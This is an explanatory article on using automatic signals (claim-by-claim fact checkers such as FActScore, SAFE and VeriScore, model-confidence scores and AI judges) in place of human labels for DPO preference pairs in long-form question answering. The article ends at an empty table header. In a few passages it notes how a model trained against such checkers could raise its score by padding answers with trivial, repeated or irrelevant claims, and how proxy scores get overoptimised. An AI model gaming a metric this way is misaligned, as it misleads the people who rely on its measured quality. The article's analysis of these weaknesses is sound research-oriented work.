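# Automatic Signals in Place of Human Feedback for Building Preference Pairs in Long-Form Question Answering

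## Preference pairs and the job of the labeller

Long-form question answering is the task of answering a question with a paragraph or more of explanation, so one answer can contain both true and false statements. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do this in stages, and one of the last stages uses preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to the same question, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training on thousands of these pairs makes the model more likely to write answers like the chosen ones. The labeller is the person or program that decides which answer is chosen. Labellers used to be people, but now they are often software, such as a program that checks an answer's statements against Wikipedia or a second language model that judges the answers.

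Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) built *ELI5*, the first large dataset for long-form question answering, from 272,000 questions on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, such as how jellyfish function without brains. The answers average about 130 words, compared with three in SQuAD, a well-known set of short-answer questions. A computer can grade a three-word answer by checking whether it matches the right one. The jellyfish question has no single right answer to match, and 63% of the questions in the dataset had at least one other answer that readers had voted up. *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (2022) found that around half the sentences in long answers don't address the question directly but do something else, such as giving an example or some background.

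### Why "which is better?" is hard

Suppose someone asks why bread goes stale, and a model produces two answers. The first is short:

> During baking, the starch in bread absorbs water and swells. As the loaf sits, the starch slowly crystallizes, so the crumb turns firm even if the bread has not dried out.

The second goes further:

As bread bakes, its starch absorbs water and swells. As the loaf sits, the starch slowly hardens into crystals and the crumb turns firm. Water also moves from the crumb into the crust, which goes leathery. Warming the loaf melts some of the crystals. Freezing it nearly stops the process, and the refrigerator is the next best place to keep it.

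The last statement is false. Bread goes stale faster in a refrigerator than on the counter.

One way to compare the two answers is to split each into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. By a rough count, the first answer has four claims, all true, and the second has eight, of which seven are true. An answer's factual precision is the share of its claims that a checker finds supported, and the short answer scores higher on it, 100% to 88%. An answer's detail level is the number of supported claims, and the long answer has more, seven to four. Neither measure reflects that the one false claim is the one a reader is most likely to act on.

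When software and a person prefer different answers, the software isn't always wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common errors in human preference data that both bear on the bread example: longer answers look more helpful, and people sometimes prefer a fluent wrong answer. It also points out that one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too verbose, in which case neither has made a mistake. Even experts often disagree when they compare long answers, according to *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023).

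### From answers to pairs

The usual pipeline has four steps. The numbers here come from *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), in which Tian, Mitchell and colleagues trained models to write more accurate biographies without human labels.

1. Sample several answers to each question, with enough randomness that they differ. Tian and colleagues drew ten short biographies for each of 296 people. These were self-generated answers, meaning that they came from the model due for training and not from people or from some other model.
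2. Score each answer. The score in this case was an estimate of how truthful the biography's claims were on average.
3. Form pairs. Tian and colleagues matched every answer with every other answer to the same prompt, marked the higher-scoring one as chosen, and threw out ties. With *n* answers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten biographies give 45, and 296 prompts give up to 13,320.
4. Train the model on the pairs.

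The third step turns the labeller's 2,960 scores into more than 13,000 labels. Each biography appears in nine pairs, so one badly wrong score can flip as many as nine labels.

Other methods change the middle steps. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, drew only two answers per prompt and had a language model compare them directly instead of scoring each one. The model compared each pair 32 times, with the order shuffled to cancel any bias towards whichever answer came first, and the majority verdict became the label.

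### What the training does with a label

Preference training rests on a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer *y* to a question *x* has a hidden quality score *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

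The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if the gap is 2.

The older way to use this model has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to estimate *r* from recorded choices. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. The best possible language model under the older objective has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(*r*/β), and rescale so that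 the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, that equation expresses the score in terms of probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the starting model, and *Z*(*x*) is the rescaling term. *Z* is a nuisance, because computing it means summing over every possible answer. But it depends only on the question. Both answers in a pair share it, so it vanishes when one subtracts one score from the other, and the Bradley-Terry model needs nothing but that difference. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the number that training tries to make small:

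$$\text{loss} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \quad \text{where } g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

In the formula, 𝒟 is the set of preference pairs, and 𝔼 means the average over them. In each pair, *x* is the question, *y_w* the chosen answer (*w* for "winner") and *y_l* the rejected one (*l* for "loser"). π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer *y*, and θ is the set of internal numbers that training adjusts. π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO began, so *g*(*y*) measures how much more likely an answer has become since then. The constant β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point.

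At the start of training the two models are identical, so *g* is zero for both answers and the loss on every pair is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. If β is 0.1, a common choice, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 10 and lowered that of the rejected one by 10, the expression inside σ is 2 and the loss falls to about 0.13. Pairs that the model still ranks contrary to their labels get the largest corrections. This helps when the labels are right, but when a label is wrong and the model already ranks the better answer higher, it pushes the model more strongly towards the worse answer.

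The formula doesn't record why *y_w* won. Suppose a careful labeller rejects the longer bread answer because of its false claim about the refrigerator. DPO then lowers the probability of that whole answer, including its seven true claims, and raises the probability of the whole shorter one. From this pair, the model could learn to be accurate about refrigerators, or it could just as well learn to write less. Only the pattern across many pairs can distinguish these lessons, and even that fails if the accurate answers also tend to be the short ones. The formula also doesn't record how much better the winner was, so DPO treats a win by an answer with 90% of its claims supported the same whether the rejected answer has 89% or 10%.

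Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, make the same criticism of overall human preferences, which don't show which part of a long text influenced the choice. Rafailov and colleagues wrote their formula with human labels in mind, but it can also use labels from a program.

### Why software took over the labelling

The main reason to replace human labellers with automatic signals is money. For *FActScore*, a study that scores biographies claim by claim, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelance fact-checkers $15 to $25 an hour to look up each claim in Wikipedia. The average biography contained between 26 and 41 claims, depending on which model wrote it, and took about 9 minutes to check. This cost about $4 per biography, or roughly $2,000 for the 505 biographies in the study. At those rates, checking the 2,960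 training biographies in Tian and colleagues' small experiment by hand would have taken about 440 hours and cost nearly $12,000.

Comparing answers is quicker than verifying them, but by less than one might guess. The workers who labelled QA-Feedback, Wu and colleagues' long-form dataset, needed about 6 minutes per question even with the relevant source passages in front of them. Each question cost $1.65, for which a worker either marked the errors in one answer or compared four answers in all six possible pairs, at about 28 cents a pair.

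Software is far cheaper. In 2023, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated 6 cents for a label from the language model GPT-4 on a pair of summaries, against 67 cents for a human one. Banerjee and colleagues put the gap much wider in 2026: one or two cents for a synthetic pair, including the cost of writing the answers, against an estimated $1.30 for a human-labelled pair. Their accounts also show where the money goes. For general helpfulness data, generating about 105,000 conversations cost $16, and judging them cost $1,053. The label is the expensive part even when no person is involved. (These figures cover summaries and chat, and checking a long factual answer properly would cost more by either route.)

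Five kinds of automatic signal now serve in place of human labels for long answers. A claim-by-claim fact checker splits an answer into atomic claims and counts how many of them a reference source supports. A model-confidence method needs no reference source. It turns each claim into a question, asks a language model that question many times, and treats consistent replies as a sign that the claim is true. An attribute classifier flags whether a stretch of text has one particular fault, such as a false or irrelevant statement. A preference reward model learns from pairwise choices and gives any answer a single score for overall quality. An AI judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare answers.

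Several of these signals depend on human labour. Wu and colleagues trained their attribute classifiers on about 2,800 examples in which workers had marked errors. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) later reused those classifiers in a variant of DPO to approximate unobserved human judgement. Preference reward models are usually trained on human choices too. In such cases, the human labelling happens earlier. Developers pay once for a few thousand judgements, and software extends them, along with any biases the workers had, to any number of new answers.

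### Agreement and training outcome

A labeller can be evaluated on agreement or on training outcome. Agreement is how often the labeller picks the same answer as people did on pairs they have already judged. Training outcome is whether people find a model's answers better after it has learned from the labeller's pairs. High agreement does not guarantee a better model, but benchmarks for reward models encourage that assumption because they mostly report agreement.

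Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still teach poorly if it gives almost identical scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce. Reinforcement learning then has little difference in score to learn from, and true quality rises more slowly than it would under a less accurate reward model that spreads its scores out. They also proved that the best reward model for one language model need not be the best for another, and their experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, supported the theory. These results concern methods that train directly on the scores. DPO discards the size of the gap between scores, so this exact failure doesn't carry over.

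But something similar happened in DPO training when Tian and colleagues tested variants of their model-confidence signal. The signal measures consistency, which requires grouping a model's repeated replies by meaning. One variant did this with simple word matching and the other with GPT-3.5, which ought to be better at recognising a paraphrase. Word matching produced the better training data. In one comparison, 84% of the claims in the resulting biographies were correct, against 79% with GPT-3.5, although the two were nearly level on medical questions. Tian and colleagues suspect that word matching errs in the same direction every time, while GPT-3.5 errs in both directions. If they are right, word matching could give better labels even if its errors are larger, because an error common to both answers cancels out when they are compared, while a smaller but erratic one can flip the label.

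Agreement also reflects only the test pairs, which people judged before training began. Training then moves the model towards whatever scores well, including answers unlike any in the test. This can lead to overoptimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls.

Training on human labels can also make a model worse. Banerjee and colleagues trained three model families on pairs from several sources and measured win rate, the share of comparisons in which an AI judge picked the model's answer over a reference answer. One source, SHP, infers preferences from people's votes on Reddit. In all three families, models trained on SHP had a lower win rate than the untrained baseline. Models trained on HelpSteer3, where annotators compared assistant answers under written guidelines, kept improving with more data. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic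 pairs did at least as well as any human source on helpfulness. With $13,000 of data, HelpSteer3 beat the best synthetic result in two of the three families.

We can use those win rates to answer the second question only to the extent that the AI judge's preferences match people's. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, the judge agreed with two human annotators, both study authors, 72% and 76% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. That's respectable, but 50 comparisons is a small sample. It also can't rule out a bias shared with the different AI judge that labelled the synthetic pairs. If the two judges share preferences that people don't have, the synthetic data will look better than it is.

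## Checking biographies claim by claim: FActScore and its successors

Many later claim-by-claim checkers build on FActScore. Min and colleagues first paid people to label the claims in a set of biographies, then built software to reproduce the result, so they could measure how far the software differed from the people. They chose biographies because most sentences in one are specific enough to look up, and because Wikipedia covers people fairly well. An explanation of why bread goes stale is harder to check because its sentences are less specific and Wikipedia covers the subject less well.

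### The human labels

The dataset covers 183 people from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, ranging from the famous to the obscure. The researchers asked three systems for a biography of each person. InstructGPT and ChatGPT wrote from memory, while PerplexityAI searched the web first.

InstructGPT first split each biography into atomic claims. Annotators then corrected the splits, dividing claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Freelance fact-checkers labelled a claim "irrelevant" if it was unrelated to the person or only elaborated on an earlier unsupported claim. They labelled every other claim "supported" or "not supported" according to English Wikipedia, so a true claim that Wikipedia omits counts as "not supported".

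The score for one answer *y* is its factual precision:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

Here 𝒜_y is the list of claims in the answer, *C* is the reference source, and each term in the sum is 1 if *C* supports the claim and 0 otherwise. Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so they lower the score as much as false ones. Every claim has equal weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as an invented criminal record.

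A system's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it didn't refuse. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure.

Two freelancers independently labelled a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of the claims from InstructGPT, 90% of those from ChatGPT and 88% of those from PerplexityAI. About 70% of their disagreements were over debatable claims, such as whether Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. Wikipedia calls him an inventor in the title of its article, but he patented a metal detector some forty years after Alexander Graham Bell had invented one.

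### The automatic estimator

The software version has four steps.

1. InstructGPT splits each sentence into claims, this time without human correction.
2. A search program goes through the person's Wikipedia page in short passages and picks the five most relevant to the claim.
3. A language model reads those passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?" Whichever word the model finds more probable becomes the verdict.
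4. The program divides the number of supported claims by the total and averages over all the biographies.

The researchers tried several versions of the third step. A model based on Meta's LLaMA labeled the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian as supported, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. To counter such errors, they added a test that hides each word of the claim in turn and measures how well a second model can fill it in from Wikipedia. A claim then had to pass both this test and the LLaMA-based model's check to count as supported.

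Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2%, meaning the gap between a system's estimated FActScore and its human one. They also measured how well each checker found the individual claims people marked as unsupported. This measure, F1, combines the share of the checker's rejections that were right with the share of unsupported claims it caught, and a perfect checker scores 100. Each cell below gives the system's FActScore error in percentage points, followed by the F1.

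| Checker | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's biographies | PerplexityAI's biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 7.5 / 52.2 | 8.3 / 45.0 | 21.5 / 25.7 |
| LLaMA with retrieval | 14.1 / 78.7 | 17.1 / 61.9 | 0.1 / 51.1 |
| LLaMA with retrieval and word-hiding | 1.4 / 83.2 | 0.4 / 70.5 | 9.9 / 53.3 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 5.1 / 87.5 | 6.8 / 80.2 | 0.8 / 65.8 |

No single checker keeps its error under 2% for every system. The headline figure comes from choosing the best checker for each system, and someone evaluating a new system couldn't identify that checker without human labels.

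The best checker also depends on which of the two measures is used. LLaMA with retrieval estimated PerplexityAI's average to within 0.1 points, although its F1 was only 51. A coin flip estimated InstructGPT's average better than LLaMA with retrieval did, because the true figure happens to be near 50%. ChatGPT was the best of the four at judging single claims in every column, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, which made its estimated averages higher. LLaMA with the word-hiding test made more mistakes, but they went in both directions and largely cancelled out.

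A checker whose errors cancel out is good enough for ranking whole systems. Both of the stronger checkers ranked the three systems correctly, and their scores for 13 other sets of biographies had a correlation of 0.99.

### From system averages to pair labels

A preference pair contains only two answers, so a checker's errors have little chance to cancel. Suppose two answers have 20 claims each, 16 of them true in the better answer and 15 in the other. A checker misjudges 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and its mistakes are independent. On average, it will count 16 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 14.8 supported claims in the better answer and 15 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 14.0 in the other, which shrinks the real gap of one claim to 0.8.

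Each verdict adds a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With 40 verdicts, the gap between the two counts has a variance of 3.6 and a standard deviation of about 1.9, more than twice the gap itself. Treat the gap *D* as normally distributed, and let *D* > 0.5 stand for a lead of at least one claim:

$$P(D > 0.5) \approx 56\%, \qquad P(-0.5 < D < 0.5) \approx 19\%, \qquad P(D < -0.5) \approx 25\%$$

So the checker ranks the pair correctly 56% of the time, ties it 19% and reverses it 25%. If the developers discard the ties, about three in ten of the remaining labels are wrong.

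Suppose the same checker scores 500 answers from each of two systems, one that always writes answers like the first and one that always writes answers like the second. It would estimate their precision at about 74% and 70%, when the true figures are 80% and 75%. Both estimates are too low, but random error moves each by only about 0.3 points, so the checker would almost never rank the two systems in the wrong order.

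One remedy is to keep a pair only when the checker's counts differ by some minimum. For the pair with 16 and 15 true claims, the same approximation gives:

| Minimum gap in supported claims | Chance of keeping the pair | Chance that a kept label is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 70% |
| 2 | 47% | 76% |
| 3 | 23% | 82% |
| 4 | 9% | 87% |

The minimum gap helps even more by changing which pairs are kept. If the answers have 16 and 12 true claims, a minimum gap of 3 keeps the pair 64% of the time, and the label is then almost always right. In a mixed batch, most of the remaining pairs will be clear ones like this.

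With this minimum, developers must sample and check more answers to get the same number of pairs. They must also set the minimum carefully when answers differ in length, because one wrong verdict changes the precision of a 20-claim answer by 5 percentage points and that of a 5-claim answer by 20. The minimum does not protect against errors that consistently favour one kind of answer.

### SAFE and the comparison with human annotators

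*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Google DeepMind, 2024) introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE replaces the single Wikipedia page with Google Search and adds two steps after extraction. A language model first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with its title, and then drops claims it labels irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, the model sends Google up to five queries and rates the claim based on the results.

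According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE gave the same verdict as human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims, at around a twentieth of the cost. The DeepMind researchers relabelled a sample of 100 disagreements themselves, using Google Search, and judged SAFE right in 76 of them. They described SAFE's performance as "superhuman", but Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the field's claims, objected that this might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker.

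That objection is a little unfair to the workers. SAFE's developers tested it only on the FActScore biographies, for which Min and colleagues had hired freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise and had passed a two-hour qualification test. A bigger problem is that the freelancers had to judge whether Wikipedia supported a claim, while SAFE judged whether Google results did. When a claim was true but missing from Wikipedia, a freelancer who followed the instructions would mark it as not supported and then lose to SAFE in the second round of labelling. Some of SAFE's 76 wins may have happened this way.

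The second round also left out the claims on which SAFE and the freelancers agreed. If both were right about all of those claims, SAFE's overall accuracy would be about 93%, but both could have been wrong about some of them.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. Three annotators with full internet access labelled 786 claims from biographies, and their majority verdict served as the truth. The researchers compared FActScore and SAFE with their own checker, BAFE, which checks claims against Wikipedia first and searches Google only for those Wikipedia doesn't support.

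| Checker | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | under 1 minute |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

SAFE does much better than FActScore here, but it's well short of 93%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that SAFE's five searches per claim often return duplicates, and that short search snippets cause errors by leaving out context. The test can't show whether SAFE beats a person who has the same search engine, because it uses such people's verdicts as the correct answers. The evidence so far is that SAFE beats people limited to Wikipedia on questions that need other sources too.

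BAFE's error rate of about 11% is close to the 10% in the pair example, so that example describes a good checker on easy material.

### VeriScore and answers that are not biographies

Long answers to everyday questions contain analogies, advice and causal explanations as well as facts. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, give the example of an answer that compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero cape. FActScore and SAFE extract everything, including such comparisons, so they may lower the answer's score because they can't verify the comparison. SAFE's relevance filter doesn't solve this. When Song and colleagues ran it on five texts, it removed 11% of the 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant.

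VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The extractor processes an answer one sentence at a time. Its input also includes the question, up to three earlier sentences and the next one, so it can replace pronouns such as "his" with names without a separate rewriting step. Each claim is then used as a Google query, and a language model judges the claim from the titles and snippets of up to ten results. A claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it.

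Three people compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts. They were instructed to choose the list with the most verifiable content, and they chose VeriScore's 93% of the time. VeriScore is designed to produce such lists, so this is strong evidence that its extractor works as intended, but it doesn't show that its scores can be used to pick better answers.

Verification is VeriScore's weaker step. Annotators who checked 320 claims against the search results found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. VeriScore merges the last two groups, so "unsupported" nearly always means that the search found too little evidence. For example, it rejected the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No snippet mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers, and the researchers couldn't settle the matter by searching further.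 Claims from answers to ELI5 questions are also longer than claims from biographies, averaging 12 words against 7, and a longer claim has more parts that need support. A checker like this may well favour an answer that lists dates over one that explains causes.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, audited VeriScore by having two of the authors label 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. On the claims where the two agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Together these figures imply that it rejected about one supported claim in five and accepted about one unsupported claim in fifteen. If we put those rates into the pair example, the checker ranks the pair correctly 54% of the time, ties it 16% and reverses it 30%. (This is only a rough guide, because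 the sample deliberately balanced accepted and rejected claims.)

The extraction step also adds noise. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, fewer than half yielded the same list of claims both times.

VeriScore remains in use despite this. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) adopted it because it covers a wider range of topics than FActScore, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main metric. Newer checkers are mostly designed to use fewer model calls and searches. As *ElementCheck* (2026) describes them, VeriFastScore trains a small model to extract and verify all the claims in roughly one pass, and FaStFact skips the search for claims that a model can judge with confidence. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims and stores evidence for reuse to avoid repeat searches.

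### What a claim count misses

Factual precision does not penalize omissions. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that scores well without explaining how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Precision also tends to fall as answers get longer. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, 94.5% of the claims were supported at 100 words and 90.5% at 500 words. Their experiments suggest that the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably and then adds less reliable details. A labeller that uses precision alone will therefore tend to favour short answers.

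SAFE's developers tried to fix this with a combined score called F1@K, which VeriScore also uses. If an answer has *S* supported claims out of *T*, then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

*K* is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain, and VeriScore sets it to the median number of claims that models produce for that kind of question. The choice of *K* can decide which answer is labeled as better. Of the two answers about stale bread, the short one has 4 true claims out of 4 and the long one has 7 out of 8. The short answer wins by 1.00 to 0.93 with *K* = 4, but loses by 0.89 to 0.93 with *K* = 5.

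The formula can also reward unnecessary length. On a set of questions that mostly need short answers, Song and colleagues found that 74.7% of GPT-4o's claims were supported, compared with 72.7% of Claude 3 Haiku's. With *K* set to 4, Haiku still got the higher score because it averaged 5.5 claims per answer, while GPT-4o averaged 3.4.

Scoring also requires a rule for answers that contain no claims. Amatya and colleagues gave them a precision of zero. Excluding them instead would have raised precision from 10% to 78% for one model that mostly replied with a single word.

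Trivial and repeated claims earn full credit. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could achieve perfect precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. Real answers contain milder repetition. In one biography that Amatya and colleagues examined, VeriScore separately credited two nearly identical statements that the subject was a community leader. They also used a language model to filter out claims that were true but irrelevant to the question. For an untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this lowered precision from 35% to 28% on biographies and from 62% to 49% on more general questions. The true drop is probably smaller, because a human audit confirmed only 55% of the filter's removals. Even so, a model trained directly against such a checker could easily raise its score by adding true claims that are trivial, repeated or irrelevant.

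Claims that are each true can also mislead when put together. Suppose someone asks how to stop bread going stale, and the answer is that refrigerated bread takes longer to go mouldy and that many people keep their bread in the refrigerator. Both statements are true, but most readers would wrongly conclude that refrigeration prevents staling. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats this as a limit of such methods, since readers can infer more than a claim strictly says. The survey also found no established criterion for splitting a claim into atoms without changing its truth. Splitting can also lose part of a sentence's meaning. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that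 one strengthened the other.

### Gaps in the reference source

A checker treats a true claim as false when it can't find the claim in its source. Min and colleagues searched the web beyond Wikipedia for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about obscure people and found support for three. One of the three gave the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia didn't mention.

Later tests suggest a larger problem. Amatya and colleagues checked one set of biography claims twice with the same verifier, first against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. For models that wrote full-length answers, precision fell by about 20 points, and the ranking of the models changed.

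*FactAlign* (2024) seems to point the other way. It replaced Google with a Wikipedia search inside SAFE and reported very little effect. The numbers of supported and unsupported claims per answer correlated with the original counts at 0.93 and 0.82, respectively. But longer answers tend to have more supported claims whatever the source, which raises such a correlation, and a drop that affects every answer equally doesn't lower it. Pair labels depend on how answers rank, so the 2026 result is more worrying.

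The gaps are wider on specialised subjects. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 621 claims from research reports that AI agents had written in fields such as public health and environmental engineering. SAFE was right on 55.9% of the claims and VeriScore on 52.5%, while labelling every claim as supported would have been right on about 60%. Both checkers wrongly rejected most of the supported claims, with SAFE accepting only 41% of them and VeriScore 37%. The evidence for a technical claim is often spread across a whole paper, but these checkers read only snippets.

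Specialists with PhD-level training also struggled to judge claims from their own fields. The researchers included hidden test claims with known answers, most of which contained planted errors. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. After three more rounds, in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI checkers, they reached 90.9%. Huang and colleagues' own checker, which reads whole documents, was right on 83.4% of the 621 claims. It cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or about $35 for an answer with 30 claims, almost nine times the cost of a freelancer's check of a FActScore biography.

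## Fact checks and model confidence as labels: the FactTune experiment

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that training on FActScore's labels could make a model's biographies and medical answers more accurate, even though FActScore gets about three in ten close pairs wrong. Their method, FactTune, was the first full demonstration that software could label preference pairs for factual accuracy without human help. They also tested a second labeller, which uses a model's own confidence instead of Wikipedia, so the experiment compares the two on the same answers.

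FactTune's results are dated because they come from small models, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-1 and Llama-2 from 2023. Current models make fewer and different mistakes, so they may not show gains of the same size. The design remains more relevant than the results, and later confidence-based methods mostly try to fix its flaws or reduce the computation it needs.

### Two ways to score one biography

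The fact-check and confidence labellers both first use GPT-3.5 to split the answer into atomic claims. The fact-check labeller then uses FActScore to check the claims against Wikipedia and scores the answer by its factual precision.

1. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A vaguer question, such as "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", might draw the answer "basketball" and make the model look unsure about the cello.
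2. Llama-1 answers the question 20 times, with enough randomness that the answers can differ.
3. A program groups the answers that mean the same thing. The simplest version puts two answers together if they contain the same words, ignoring common ones such as "the".
4. The share of answers in the largest group is the confidence for that claim. The average over all the claims is the score for the biography.

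Suppose a biography gives Ma's year of birth as 1955. GPT-3.5 writes the question "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and 14 of the 20 answers are 1955 while the other six are 1953. The confidence is 14/20, or 0.7. Tian and colleagues added an alternative, called expected confidence, when they published the work at a conference in 2024. It squares each group's share and adds up the results:

$$\text{max confidence} = \max_i p_i = 0.7, \qquad \text{expected confidence} = \sum_i p_i^2 = 0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

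Expected confidence is the chance that two answers drawn at random from these proportions agree. In training, the two versions performed about equally well.

Neither number depends on the year in the biography. If the biography had said 1951, GPT-3.5 would have written the same question, Llama-1 would have given the same 20 answers, and the false claim would also have scored 0.7. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) point out this weakness in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*. In effect, the labeller scores how reliably the model can answer questions about the subjects a biography brings up.

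Tian and colleagues intended something like this, because they wanted to steer the model towards topics on which it is usually right. But it leads to odd labels. A biography that mentions only Ma's birth year (0.7) and his instrument (1.0) averages 0.85. A second biography adds the name of a teacher. The largest group of the model's answers about the teacher holds only five of the 20, so the name scores 0.25 and the average is (0.7 + 1.0 + 0.25)/3 = 0.65. The first biography becomes the chosen answer even if it has the wrong birth year and everything in the second is true.

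The method also takes a lot of compute. A biography with 20 claims needs 400 short answers from Llama-1, so a training set of 2,960 such biographies needs about 1.2 million. It also needs GPT-3.5 calls to extract the claims and write the questions.

### The pairs

Alongside the biographies, which gave up to 13,320 pairs, the experiment had a medical set of about the same size. It covered 150 common conditions, with six questions about each condition and six answers to each question. Before ties, that gives

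$$ 150 \times 6 \times \binom{6}{2} = 900 \times 15 = 13{,}500$$

pairs. Tian and colleagues kept every untied pair, however small the difference in score. By the arithmetic for close pairs, many of those labels must have been wrong.

Llama-1 wrote all the answers and supplied all the confidence samples, both for its own training and for Llama-2's. Llama-2 therefore learned from an older model's answers, and its "model confidence" labels measured that model's confidence.

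Before DPO, the researchers trained each model to imitate all the sampled answers, good and bad. This supervised model is the natural baseline because it has seen the same text without any labels. For Llama-2, they also compared against Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences for general use.

### Accuracy and length

The first version of the study tested the models on 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were not in the training data. FActScore counted the correct and incorrect claims. For the medical answers, GPT-3.5 also removed correct claims that were irrelevant to the question. These are the averages per answer for Llama-2:

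| Model | Biographies: correct / incorrect claims | Biographies: share correct | Medical: correct / incorrect claims | Medical: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 12.19 / 5.19 | 70.1% | 11.75 / 6.75 | 63.5% |
| Llama-2-Chat (human preferences) | 19.03 / 6.41 | 74.8% | 9.63 / 5.50 | 63.6% |
| DPO with fact-check labels | 17.06 / 2.00 | 89.5% | 12.53 / 3.47 | 78.3% |
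| DPO with confidence labels | 11.31 / 2.06 | 84.6% | 11.41 / 4.80 | 70.4% |

With fact-check labels, the biographies gained about five correct claims and lost about three incorrect ones compared with the supervised model's. The medical answers also had more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones. The model therefore didn't raise its share of correct claims simply by writing less.

Training on confidence labels shortened the biographies by four claims on average, roughly one correct and three incorrect. Cutting four claims at random would have removed about three correct ones and one incorrect one, so the model had learned to cut selectively. The chat model's biographies had 19 true claims and six false ones, compared with 11 true and two false after this training, so which is better depends on what the reader wants the biography for.

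The 2024 version used a larger test set, with 125 people and 100 conditions, along with slightly different training data and prompts. The results for fact-check labels held up, but the confidence labels looked weaker on biographies:

| Model | Biographies: correct / incorrect claims | Biographies: share correct | Medical: correct / incorrect claims | Medical: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
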